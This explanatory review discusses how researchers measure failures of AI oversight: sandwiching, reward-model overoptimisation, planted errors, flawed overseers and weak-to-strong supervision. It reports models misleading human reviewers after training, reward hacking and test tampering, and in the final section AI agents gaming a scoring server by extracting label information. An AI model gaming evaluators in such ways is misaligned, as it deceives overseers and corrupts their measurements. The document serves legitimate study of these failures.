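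For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (short pieces of text). The limit might have encouraged dense programs that reviewers found hard to read. They did not retrain a model with these problems fixed. The programming result seems sturdier than the reading one, because running two tests gives some evidence about a program whether or not the model saw the whole task. But it is based on only ten reviewers, and the test for a rise in their error rates gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

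According to the re-analysis, the original researchers replied that they had limited the reward model deliberately, since people who evaluate AI outputs also work with limited information. The first author added that the human judges in an earlier experiment, which supplied data for the task-specific reward, had not seen the whole story either. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll answer that those judges had other information to help them, and that the original paper never mentions these features of the set-up. An appendix to that paper does list the training inputs, and the story is not among them, but readers could easily overlook this because the main text presents the method as standard practice.

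The reply is partly reasonable, because real evaluators often lack information. But the reviewers in the study had the story and three minutes to search it, while the reward model that stood in for them did not have the story. Developers who wanted a model to answer questions about a text would also normally give it the text.

None of this makes the ground-truth labels less reliable, and the reviewers did accept more wrong answers after training. Labels can show that a gap has grown, but finding out why requires an experiment that changes only the suspected cause.

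Wen and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind. They trained a model on R\* itself instead of an imitation of human judgment, and had reviewers judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the ordinary training rewards. This is good evidence that the flawed reward was responsible. But replacing the whole reward removes every flaw at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ordinary weaknesses in human judgment from the effect of a reward model that had no story to read. The improvement in correctness is also somewhat at odds with the claim that the model could not learn to answer correctly, though it may have come from the minority of questions that the shortened stories could answer.

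The coin example shows how this can happen even with perfect ground truth. Suppose a model writes the largest-coin-first program, the reviewer accepts it, and the program then fails the full test suite. Someone who concluded that training taught the model to exploit the reviewer's habit of trying everyday coins could be wrong, because the suite would have given the same result if a bug had cut off the half of the task description that mentioned unusual coins.

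Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say that this has already happened in commercial products trained on users' ratings. But they object that this experiment shows little about how often it happens in standard training.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also reach the right verdict by luck or through a misunderstanding. Suppose a reviewer rejects the largest-coin-first program because they wrongly believe it fails when the amount is zero. An experiment that only counted verdicts would record this as a success. But the reviewer would accept the same program if a comment explained how it handles zero, and a developer who followed the reviewer's advice would leave the real bug in place.

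*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets that can be used to detect when a weaker judge has been fooled. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. Each contains correct and flawed solutions, and most of the flawed ones come with an expert's description of what is wrong. A judge first has to say whether a solution is flawed, and then identify the flaw.

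Some models were much better at telling flawed solutions from correct ones than at saying what the flaw was. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at the first task but worse than both at the second. The three models would have looked roughly equal in an experiment that recorded only verdicts.

The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right conclusion by bad reasoning. For example, an argument might correctly say that a program is wrong but blame a line that works. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these arguments and a human expert in 26%, compared with 77% and 60% for flawed arguments about programs in general. Looking through the failures, the researchers found that both models and people tended to miss subtle errors when they agreed with the conclusion.

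These scores depend on another AI model, which decided whether a judge's description of a flaw matched the expert's. A judge who found a real flaw that the expert had missed would therefore lose credit. Experts also agreed less often about the nature of a flaw than about whether one existed, which probably explains some of the low scores. Even so, the results give a reason to ask judges for explanations as well as verdicts.

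The same problem can affect a whole experiment. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, went back to the data from the first sandwiching study. On the exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. The difference was larger in a second set of data from the same team. Harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also suggests that participants answered when they already knew the answer and otherwise took the model's word for it.

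A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could raise scores. If participants either knew the answer to an exam question or guessed among the four options, they would have to know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone, with lucky guesses adding the other 14 points. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they did not know, and the model was right on 57.2% of those questions, they would score about 76%, close to the 75.4% that participants scored in the experiment.

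This doesn't prove that participants used the strategy. The model was probably less accurate on the questions people couldn't answer, and people are sometimes wrong about what they know. For the reading task, the same calculation gives 72%, almost five points less than participants achieved. Recchia and colleagues also found no link in that task between the length of a conversation and its result. But on the exam questions, participants could have done better than either they or the model would alone without ever catching the model in a mistake. If that is how they did it, the gain would shrink as models became able to answer every question their users can.

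### Confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments to see how people judge a model when they know little about the subject themselves. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, and each had two possible answers. The participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave an initial answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of the model's answers. They moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so the questioning helped somewhat. In 40 conversations, participants reached the right answer after drawing contradictions out of the model or combining what they had learned from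 several questions.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy. But when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments did better. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

The second experiment gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Some also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, and neither group did better than the model.

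Participants became more confident in the model's answers after their research, including the wrong ones. This also happened among those paid $15 per correct answer. The researchers attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A participant who expected the model to be right might check one of its claims, find it true, and become more confident in the conclusion even though the mistake was elsewhere.

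This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it has a similar weakness to that of the reading study. People might become more confident in a wrong answer because the easiest sources to find are misleading, whether or not they have seen the model's view. To separate these two causes, an experiment needs people who research the same questions without seeing an answer first. Recchia and colleagues had only ten such people, who were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, it is hard to say whether seeing the model's answer did any harm.

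The results still matter for choosing a reference evaluator. Researchers usually consider one judge better placed than another if it has more time, better sources or stronger incentives. Here, participants with all three did no better than someone who just trusted the model. Recchia and colleagues knew which answers were wrong because specialists had written or checked the questions. Without those specialists, the participants' growing confidence would have looked like confirmation that the model was right.

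The timing of the reference evaluator's verdict also matters. Readers supplied the answers for QuALITY before Wen and colleagues trained their models, so the models' arguments could not have influenced them. In the full sandwiching design, experts review what the model has produced and are open to the same influence as everyone else. Recchia and colleagues suggest that merely guessing what a capable model would say could bias an evaluator. Experts can protect themselves by writing down their own answer first, but that is difficult when the output is a long piece of work with no single correct version.

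### When the experts fall behind

Sandwiching needs people who can judge the task better than the model, and they are becoming harder to find. One dataset in *FindTheFlaws* contains medical questions with AI-written explanations, some of them flawed. The researchers scored verdicts with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge rejects correct solutions or accepts flawed ones. The best model scored 0.94 and a clinician scored 0.55. The model also identified the flaw in 80% of the flawed explanations, and the clinician did so in 34%. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

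Several clinicians provided the ground truth for this dataset, and as a group they might have done better than the one who took the test. A clinician who disagrees with a much weaker model is probably right. But given this result, it is no longer obvious that the group is right when it disagrees with the best model, even though the score still counts the model as wrong.

One response is to use AI models for the lower layers. A weak model judges a stronger model's work, and expert labels remain at the top. In the *FindTheFlaws* tests, Llama 3.3 was often weak enough to serve as the judge. Using models this way makes experiments cheaper and lets researchers keep using tasks on which the best models have overtaken individual experts. It doesn't help with tasks for which nobody has reliable labels.

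Another way to create a better-placed judge is to give an existing one more information. On the science questions, the researchers showed the model o3 a correct solution next to each flawed one and asked it to find the first error. It agreed with the person who had written the flawed solution in 79% of cases, compared with 69% for the best model that didn't see the correct solution. On a set of mathematics questions, the figures were 91% and 87%, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge didn't need to be more skilled than the other models in either case, because someone had already worked out the correct solution for it.

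## Synthetic ground truth: stand-in rewards and planted errors

An experimenter can establish ground truth even if nobody can judge the output better than the evaluator under test. One way is to declare that a particular score counts as correct. Another is to plant errors in a good piece of work and record them. This ground truth is synthetic because it comes from what the experimenter decided or changed.

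### A reward model declared to be the truth

Measuring proxy failure in RLHF takes many human judgments, because the effects can be small and researchers have to measure them repeatedly during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold model.

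The gold model labelled pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and scored the results with the gold model. Each run used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy selects the one it scores highest.

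They measured the amount of optimisation by how far it had moved the language model from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model writes an answer y with probability π₀(y) and the optimised one writes it with probability π(y), then

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model comes to favour answers that used to be rare. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues used a formula that depends only on n: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

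Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the change in the average gold score since the start. Two formulas fitted the results well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants estimated from the data, with different values for the two methods. Roughly, α determines the gain from the first steps of optimisation, and β determines how quickly further steps reverse it. The slope is zero at the peak, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

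Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. These are the results:

| d | KL | Answers to choose from (n) | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2 and is back to its starting value by d = 4, where the gold model scores the chosen answers no higher than the model's first attempts. The proxy's score would have kept rising throughout.

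Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking only at values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold score well for values up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell only after more optimisation.

In this experiment, failure means disagreement with the gold model. If the gold model overrated long-winded answers, the proxies would learn to overrate them too, and longer answers would count as an improvement. If someone optimised a language model against the gold model directly, the proxy score and the gold score would be identical, so the experiment could not show a failure however bad the answers became. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, and they call this the main limitation of their work.

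Treating the stand-in reward as the truth is not a problem if the question is only how a learned proxy diverges from its source under optimization. Studying that only requires a source that the proxy imitates imperfectly. It would be surprising if the pattern disappeared when the source was a group of people, though the constants could be quite different.

Results about remedies need more caution. Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the set-up with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained five proxies instead of one and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, this practically eliminated overoptimisation. But all five proxies learned from the same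 gold model's labels. Comparing them could reveal accidental errors in individual proxies, but an error in the gold model would affect all five, and the experiment would score it as correct. Random label flips don't imitate this kind of shared error, which human raters also make.

### How much the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons did better, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the largest KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

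√(min{log M, K})

They prove this for a simplified case in which the gold scores of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no reason to prefer any answer outside that group. The gain is therefore at most the gap between the best answer in the group and an average one. The highest of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean by about √(2 log N) standard deviations. The limit on K follows similarly, because best-of-n with a divergence of K chooses from a number of answers that grows like e^K.

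The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. Developers who allow much more drift than log M risk overoptimising, and those who allow much less waste some of their data. The benefit of adding more data also shrinks very quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better for this proxy. With noise-free labels, √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse in every case.

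The new formula describes the best gold score that developers can reach, so it levels off where the earlier curves turn down. A gold model with 70 billion parameters may well be closer to human judgment than one with 6 billion, but its scores are still correct only because the experiment defines them as correct. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

### Overseers with programmed flaws

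An experimenter can use a game's rules to define the ground truth. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) used a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model receives six good words and four bad words and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then picks words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping when it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words picked.

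An overseer scores each clue, and the language model learns from those scores. Each overseer is a short program that finds the bad word most similar to the clue and counts the good words that are more similar still. For an overseer without flaws, this count is the true score. The researchers wrote flaws into the overseers. A lazy overseer skips some good words, a negligent one skips some bad words, and a biased one treats some bad words as less similar to the clue than they are.

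Ordinary training might not happen to find these flaws, so in some runs the researchers paid the model for exploiting them:

Reward = overseer's score + s × (overseer's score − reference score)

The reference score is what an overseer without flaws would have given, and s sets the size of the bonus. When the two scores agree, the bonus is zero. With s at 0.75, the results were:

| Overseer | True score, no bonus | Overseer's score, no bonus | True score, with bonus | Overseer's score, with bonus |
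|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Lazy (skips 2 of 6 good words) | 3.06 | 2.40 | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Negligent (skips 2 of 4 bad words) | 2.78 | 4.22 | 1.73 | 4.00 |
| Biased (halves similarity of 2 of 4 bad words) | 2.69 | 4.26 | 1.46 | 3.94 |

With the negligent overseer, the bonus cut the true score by more than a third while the overseer's score hardly moved, so someone watching only the overseer's score would have seen little sign of trouble. Even without the bonus, the true score tended to level off during training while the overseer's score kept climbing, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law. With the bonus, the true score rose and then fell, which is the strong form.

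The researchers also tested ways of helping the overseer. In one, a second model criticized each clue by naming a bad word that it claimed the guesser would pick too early, and the overseer only had to check these criticisms. The negligent overseer no longer had to search the bad words itself, and the true score was 2.95 without the bonus and 2.87 with it. The same help did not work for the biased overseer, because it misjudged the criticisms too.

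*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* acknowledges that its code guaranteed that each kind of help would cover the flaw it targeted. It therefore says that anyone who claims such a result will generalise should offer, beyond a good score, an analysis of how the method makes up for the overseer's weaknesses and an argument that the same mechanism would work in the real task. For example, AI assistance might take over reading draft legislation and predicting its effects, but the overseer would still have to judge whether those effects served the law's purpose, and any bias in that judgment would remain.

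This demand is sensible but hard to meet with the best available evaluator. In the game, the researchers know that criticism corrects negligence because they wrote the negligence into it. With people, somebody first has to find the weaknesses, which is the original difficulty. The bonus has a similar limitation, since calculating it requires a reference score for every output.

*Countdown-Code* applies the same idea to language models that solve mathematical problems and can also tamper with the tests that check their answers. The proxy is whether the tests pass, and the truth is whether the mathematics is correct, which a program can check. Like the word game, this setup doesn't need a gold model, whose own errors might matter, but the task has to be simple enough for a program to score perfectly.

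### Errors planted on purpose

Planted errors can also be used in complex tasks. Suppose an experimenter edits a correct version of the coin program so that it ignores the last coin value whenever there are more than twelve values. With coins of 1 to 13 and an amount of 13, the program now uses two coins instead of one. The experimenter records the edit and this example, then has the expert review the program and runs the full test suite on it. If the program passes both checks, the experimenter knows that both were wrong, and doesn't need to be better than either at finding bugs to know this.

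*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors to test how well people check an AI judge. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI judge's scores, from 1 to 5, with its reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, but had not changed the videos. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

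An expert counted as catching a planted score if they rated their agreement with it 1 or 2 out of 5. On average, experts caught 44% of the planted scores, and they also gave a 1 or 2 to 10% of the AI scores that were about right. Larger errors were easier to spot, with experts catching 29% of the scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. The 56% they missed may not all have fooled them, because a rating of 3 counted as a miss but could have expressed doubt.

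These were individual raters, whose scores for the videos agreed only moderately, so they were far from the best available evaluator. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) comes somewhat closer because it pools many evaluators. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial reviewing tools, all from the first half of 2026. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

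All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statements about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured. Without those statements, readers couldn't rule out that the researchers had tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but none of the systems did. The AI reviewers seem to share a blind spot, but no human reviewers took part, so we can't tell whether they would miss the same errors.

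### Who holds the key

According to premise 3 of the argument against demonstrating failure at the top, any method available to the experimenter belongs to the best available evaluator. The experimenter has the record of the tampering. A defender of the premise can therefore say that the best available evaluator of the edited coin program is the expert and the suite with access to that record, and that this evaluator has not been fooled. On this view, planting an error only makes whoever has the record of it the top evaluator.

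This defence is consistent, but it saves the premise by making it much less interesting. The key covers only the outputs that somebody damaged. Developers deciding whether to trust a program that a model has just written have no key, and the best they can get is the expert and the suite, as in the blind test. If "best available" means the best evaluation obtainable for outputs of unknown quality, premise 3 is false.

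If a model had written the same faulty program by itself, the expert and the suite would see the same text and, assuming they judge consistently, would pass it again. Nobody would hold a key in this case, so even the defender would have to call them the best available evaluator, and they would have been fooled. A successful blind test therefore shows that some possible outputs would fool the best available evaluator, but not whether models ever produce them.

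The test is fair even though the experimenter could have prevented the mistake by sharing the record, because the judges have everything they would have when judging an ordinary output. It would be unfair only if the tampering removed evidence that ordinary outputs carry, for example by deleting a program's documentation.

Planting a flaw is also easier than detecting one, since the planter only has to make one flaw, while the judge has to look everywhere for it. At the extreme, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain machine-learning models can contain planted flaws that no efficient examiner can detect.

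### Changes that turn out to be harmless

The record proves that the experimenter changed something, but not always that the change made the output worse. In the coin program, running the recorded example shows whether it did. A score on a teaching video has no such check, and the AI's original score could itself have been wrong, so Dong and colleagues had to rely on judgment. They discarded 8 of their 34 planted scores as invalid. Litvak didn't check all 100 planted errors by hand and admits some unease about that.

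In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used AI models to build 1,858 pairs of research proposals. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a published machine-learning paper, and the other is a copy with one flaw added to its method. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. An evaluator has to pick the sounder proposal, and gets credit only if it is right whichever proposal comes first. The best models scored 78–79%. But when graduate students and researchers checked a sample of the pairs, their verdicts implied that only 86% were valid. A perfect judge that guessed on the invalid pairs would score about 90%, so perhaps half of the best models' apparent errors come from invalid pairs.

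Planted errors that are actually harmless distort the results more as the judge gets better. Suppose 5 out of 100 planted changes are harmless, and the judge correctly ignores them. A judge that finds 60% of the 95 real flaws will miss 38, so 5 of its 43 apparent misses will be harmless changes. A judge that finds 99% will miss about one real flaw, so roughly five of its six apparent misses will be harmless changes. When the best available evaluator is tested this way, most of its apparent failures could therefore be mistakes in the planting.

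Something similar happened in *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which tested AI reviewers on computer chip designs. The ground truth that a design was faulty was its failure in a simulation. On inspection, 6 of the 120 supposedly faulty designs worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs the reviewers had seemed to miss.

The solution is to recheck each missed error against the record. This again requires judgment, but the judgment is much easier because the checker knows where to look and what is supposed to be wrong. For a program, an input that produces a wrong answer may be enough to show that the error is real. For an essay or a research plan, people can still disagree about whether a change did any harm, and a blind test can't settle that.

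### What planters don't think of

People can plant only errors that they can think of and make, so the test leaves out errors that nobody would think of. These may be the ones most likely to get past the best evaluators. *EduPanel* contains a small example. When screening the planted scores, Dong and colleagues excluded errors that experts could recognise only with specialist knowledge from outside the video. But in one unaltered case, a biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI judge noticed the error, but all twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One of them commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

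The people who plant errors also choose how hard they are to find. Litvak's first batch was so easy that the models found nearly every error, and producing a harder set took several attempts. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models could already solve. By contrast, an AI auditor in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A catch rate depends on both the judge and the choice of planted errors, so the 44% in *EduPanel* does not estimate how often experts notice real mistakes.

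*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used two sets of bugs. Contractors planted one set in programs written by ChatGPT, trying to choose bugs that an AI critic would miss at least once in three attempts. The other set consisted of natural bugs that earlier reviewers had noticed. The planted bugs differed from the errors that models make by themselves. The natural bugs were realistic, but they were easier for people to catch because somebody had already caught every one of them. Neither set could include a natural bug that every reviewer had missed.

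Mahmud compared planted and natural bugs on the same 42 chip designs. The natural bugs came from AI-written code, and the planted ones were small automatic edits, such as swapping one operator for another. Twelve AI reviewers each judged all 42 designs with both kinds of bug. They missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that an automatic edit leaves one visibly odd symbol, whereas an AI-written bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. If so, tests with simple planted errors make reviewers look safer than they are.

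Planted errors aren't always easier, though. *DataTrace* (2026) asked models to find the causes of faults in data-processing systems. The best model located 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the real ones. Planted and real faults ranked the three models in the same order, which is encouraging, but there were only ten real incidents. The kinds of fault also did not overlap. Almost all the real ones were mistakes in logic that caused no visible error.

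Some evidence suggests that planted errors can look natural. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), programmers with more than five years of experience could not reliably tell AI-planted bugs from natural ones, and *WitnessGym* (2026) reports a similar result with AI models as the judges. So judges probably don't catch individual planted bugs merely because they look artificial. But these results don't show that planted bugs cover the whole range of natural ones, and the natural bugs used for comparison were all ones that somebody had found.

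Training also differs from planting because a person plants a flaw once, whereas an optimised model produces huge numbers of outputs and learns from whichever ones the evaluator rewards. In Wen and colleagues' study, training made the programs harder to read, and a person asked to plant a bug might not have thought to change the style of the whole program. A planted-error test can therefore show that an evaluator has a weakness without showing that a model would find it in training, and it can miss the weakness that the model would find first.

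In *Hack-Verifiable Environments Towards Evaluating Reward Hacking at Scale*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues plant opportunities to cheat in the environments where AI agents work, and design them so that they can detect when an agent takes one. The agent has to search for these opportunities itself, so the test covers what the agent does as well as what the evaluator overlooks. But the test detects only the opportunities its designers thought of, so an agent that found a different way to cheat could pass as honest.

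## Weak models supervising strong ones

Planted errors cover only the flaws that somebody thought of. Researchers can instead take a task with known answers, hide the answers from an evaluator and study its own mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model stood in for the people and a much larger one for the system. The design is related to sandwiching, but it needs no human participants, so researchers can repeat it quickly on any task that has an answer key.

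### The performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned three models for each task. Fine-tuning means giving an already trained model further training for a particular job.

1. The weak supervisor is a small model trained on true labels. It then labels a new set of examples and makes some mistakes.
2. The strong student is a large model trained on the supervisor's labels.
3. The strong ceiling is another copy of the large model, trained on true labels. Its accuracy is an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

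The hope is that the student will do better than the labels it learned from. A large model that can write complicated programs has probably learned a lot about what makes a program correct, so the weak labels may only need to indicate the task. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.6. A student that reproduced all its supervisor's answers would have a PGR of 0, and one that matched the ceiling would have a PGR of 1. PGR is negative if the student is less accurate than its supervisor. This happened for 11 of 19 types of image corruption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), where the supervisor labelled images of a different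 kind from those it had learned on.

Two of the three models learn from true labels, and all three accuracies come from comparing answers with true labels. Burns and colleagues point out that nobody will have such labels for tasks that people can't evaluate. Nobody could calculate PGR on those tasks.

The weak labels can't replace the true ones. The supervisor would score 100% against its own labels, and every disagreement would count against the student, even when the student was right. Suppose each question in the example has two possible answers, and the student repeats 55% of the supervisor's errors and gets 10% of the supervisor's correct answers wrong. The student is then right on 72% of the questions (54% where the supervisor is also right and 18% where it is wrong), and it disagrees with the supervisor on 24%. Someone without true labels could measure only the 24% disagreement. Even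 if they knew that the supervisor was 60% accurate, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 36%, if every disagreement were a new mistake, to 84%, if every disagreement were a correction.

### How much students recovered

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. The tasks were 22 sets of language questions (on subjects such as ethics and common sense), chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

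Students nearly always beat their supervisors. When a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, an early language model, labelled the language questions for GPT-4, PGR was typically about 0.5. On chess, PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the two models were closer in size. On predicting people's preferences, it was usually only about 0.1, which is discouraging for RLHF because reward models do this same task.

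A student can also learn to predict its supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor and a PGR of 0. In the experiments, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse as they learned their supervisors' errors.

Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding the student for confident predictions, including ones that contradict the weak labels. The research group EleutherAI explains that the simplest form of this method amounts to averaging the supervisor's label with the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. If the supervisor gives a claim a 40% chance of being true and the student's prediction rounds to 1, an equally weighted average gives a training target of 70%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language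 questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

The averaging also strengthens the student's confident mistakes. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) studies this danger, in which a strong model becomes confidently wrong on examples in the weak model's blind spots. Average accuracy can hide these failures, and so can PGR, because it is calculated from averages.

EleutherAI repeated the main experiment with open models, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The student beat the supervisor on all 21 datasets that were hard enough to show a difference. None of the group's modifications helped reliably. Training with the confidence term did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but that could be chance.

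True labels can also influence these results before the final scoring. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. They also tried stopping training when accuracy on the true labels peaked. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with using weak labels to decide when to stop. They describe this as cheating because people without true labels would not know when to stop.

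### Two reasons to expect lower scores

Burns and colleagues name two important differences between their setup and the situation they want to learn about. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. In the coin example, the reviewer with ten minutes approves the largest-coin-first program. A model trained on many such verdicts could learn either which programs are correct or which ones a hurried reviewer approves. What a hurried reviewer approves fits the verdicts better, because it also accounts for the mistakes, and a model that has read huge numbers of code reviews may learn it easily.

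GPT-4 had no comparable exposure to the mistakes that small language models make, so they were probably harder for it to copy. Burns and colleagues say that this may inflate today's results. The effect could be large. If the student in the numerical example repeated 90% of its supervisor's errors and missed only 2% of the questions its supervisor got right, its accuracy would be 62.8% and its PGR would fall from 0.6 to 0.14.

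The other difference is in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. GPT-4's pretraining text very probably included human discussions of questions like those in the tests, so the weak labels only had to elicit human-level answers it had already been trained on. Nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to train on. It would have to acquire superhuman abilities in another way, perhaps through reinforcement learning, and weak labels might be worse at eliciting them. This too would make today's results overly optimistic.

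Burns and colleagues tested part of this second worry with images. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from images without labels. These models still did much better than AlexNet, so a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen labelled answers beforehand. But people can easily say what is in a photograph, so the experiment doesn't show that weak labels can draw out abilities that people lack.

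Both differences bias PGR upwards by an unknown amount, so there is no way to correct a PGR of 0.6 for them. As one check, Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models. The children would make human errors, and adults would still know the right answers.

### Claude agents and a PGR of 0.97

A program can calculate PGR, which makes weak-to-strong training a convenient problem for AI agents to research. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave it to nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, small open models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. In the main task, the student had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The training data came from two public collections of human preferences, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also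 included questions from two other benchmarks.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Their methods were mostly combinations of familiar ideas. One method estimated how likely the supervisor was to be wrong about each example and corrected its labels accordingly. Another trained the student first on the half of the examples the supervisor was most confident about.

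The researchers moved the true labels from the agents' workspace to a separate server, which scored each set of predictions and returned a PGR. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the labels still guided the search for a method even though they were not in the training data. True labels similarly guide the stopping point in the version that Burns and colleagues call cheating. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, which is used to choose between methods. A fair final score needs data that played no part in that choice.

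Choosing the best of many submissions can raise the score even when none is better than the others. In the earlier example, a test with 1,000 questions would measure the student's 72% accuracy with a standard error of about 1.4 points, or 0.07 in PGR. If someone submitted 100 equally good students with independent chance errors, the highest score would typically be about 2.5 standard errors too high, so a true PGR of 0.6 would look like 0.78. The effect is usually smaller in practice because similar students make many of the same errors.

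Some agents also exploited the scoring by extracting information about the labels from the server's replies or by finding patterns in the data that let them answer without the supervisor. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, and found that limiting submissions prevented the tricks only if the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

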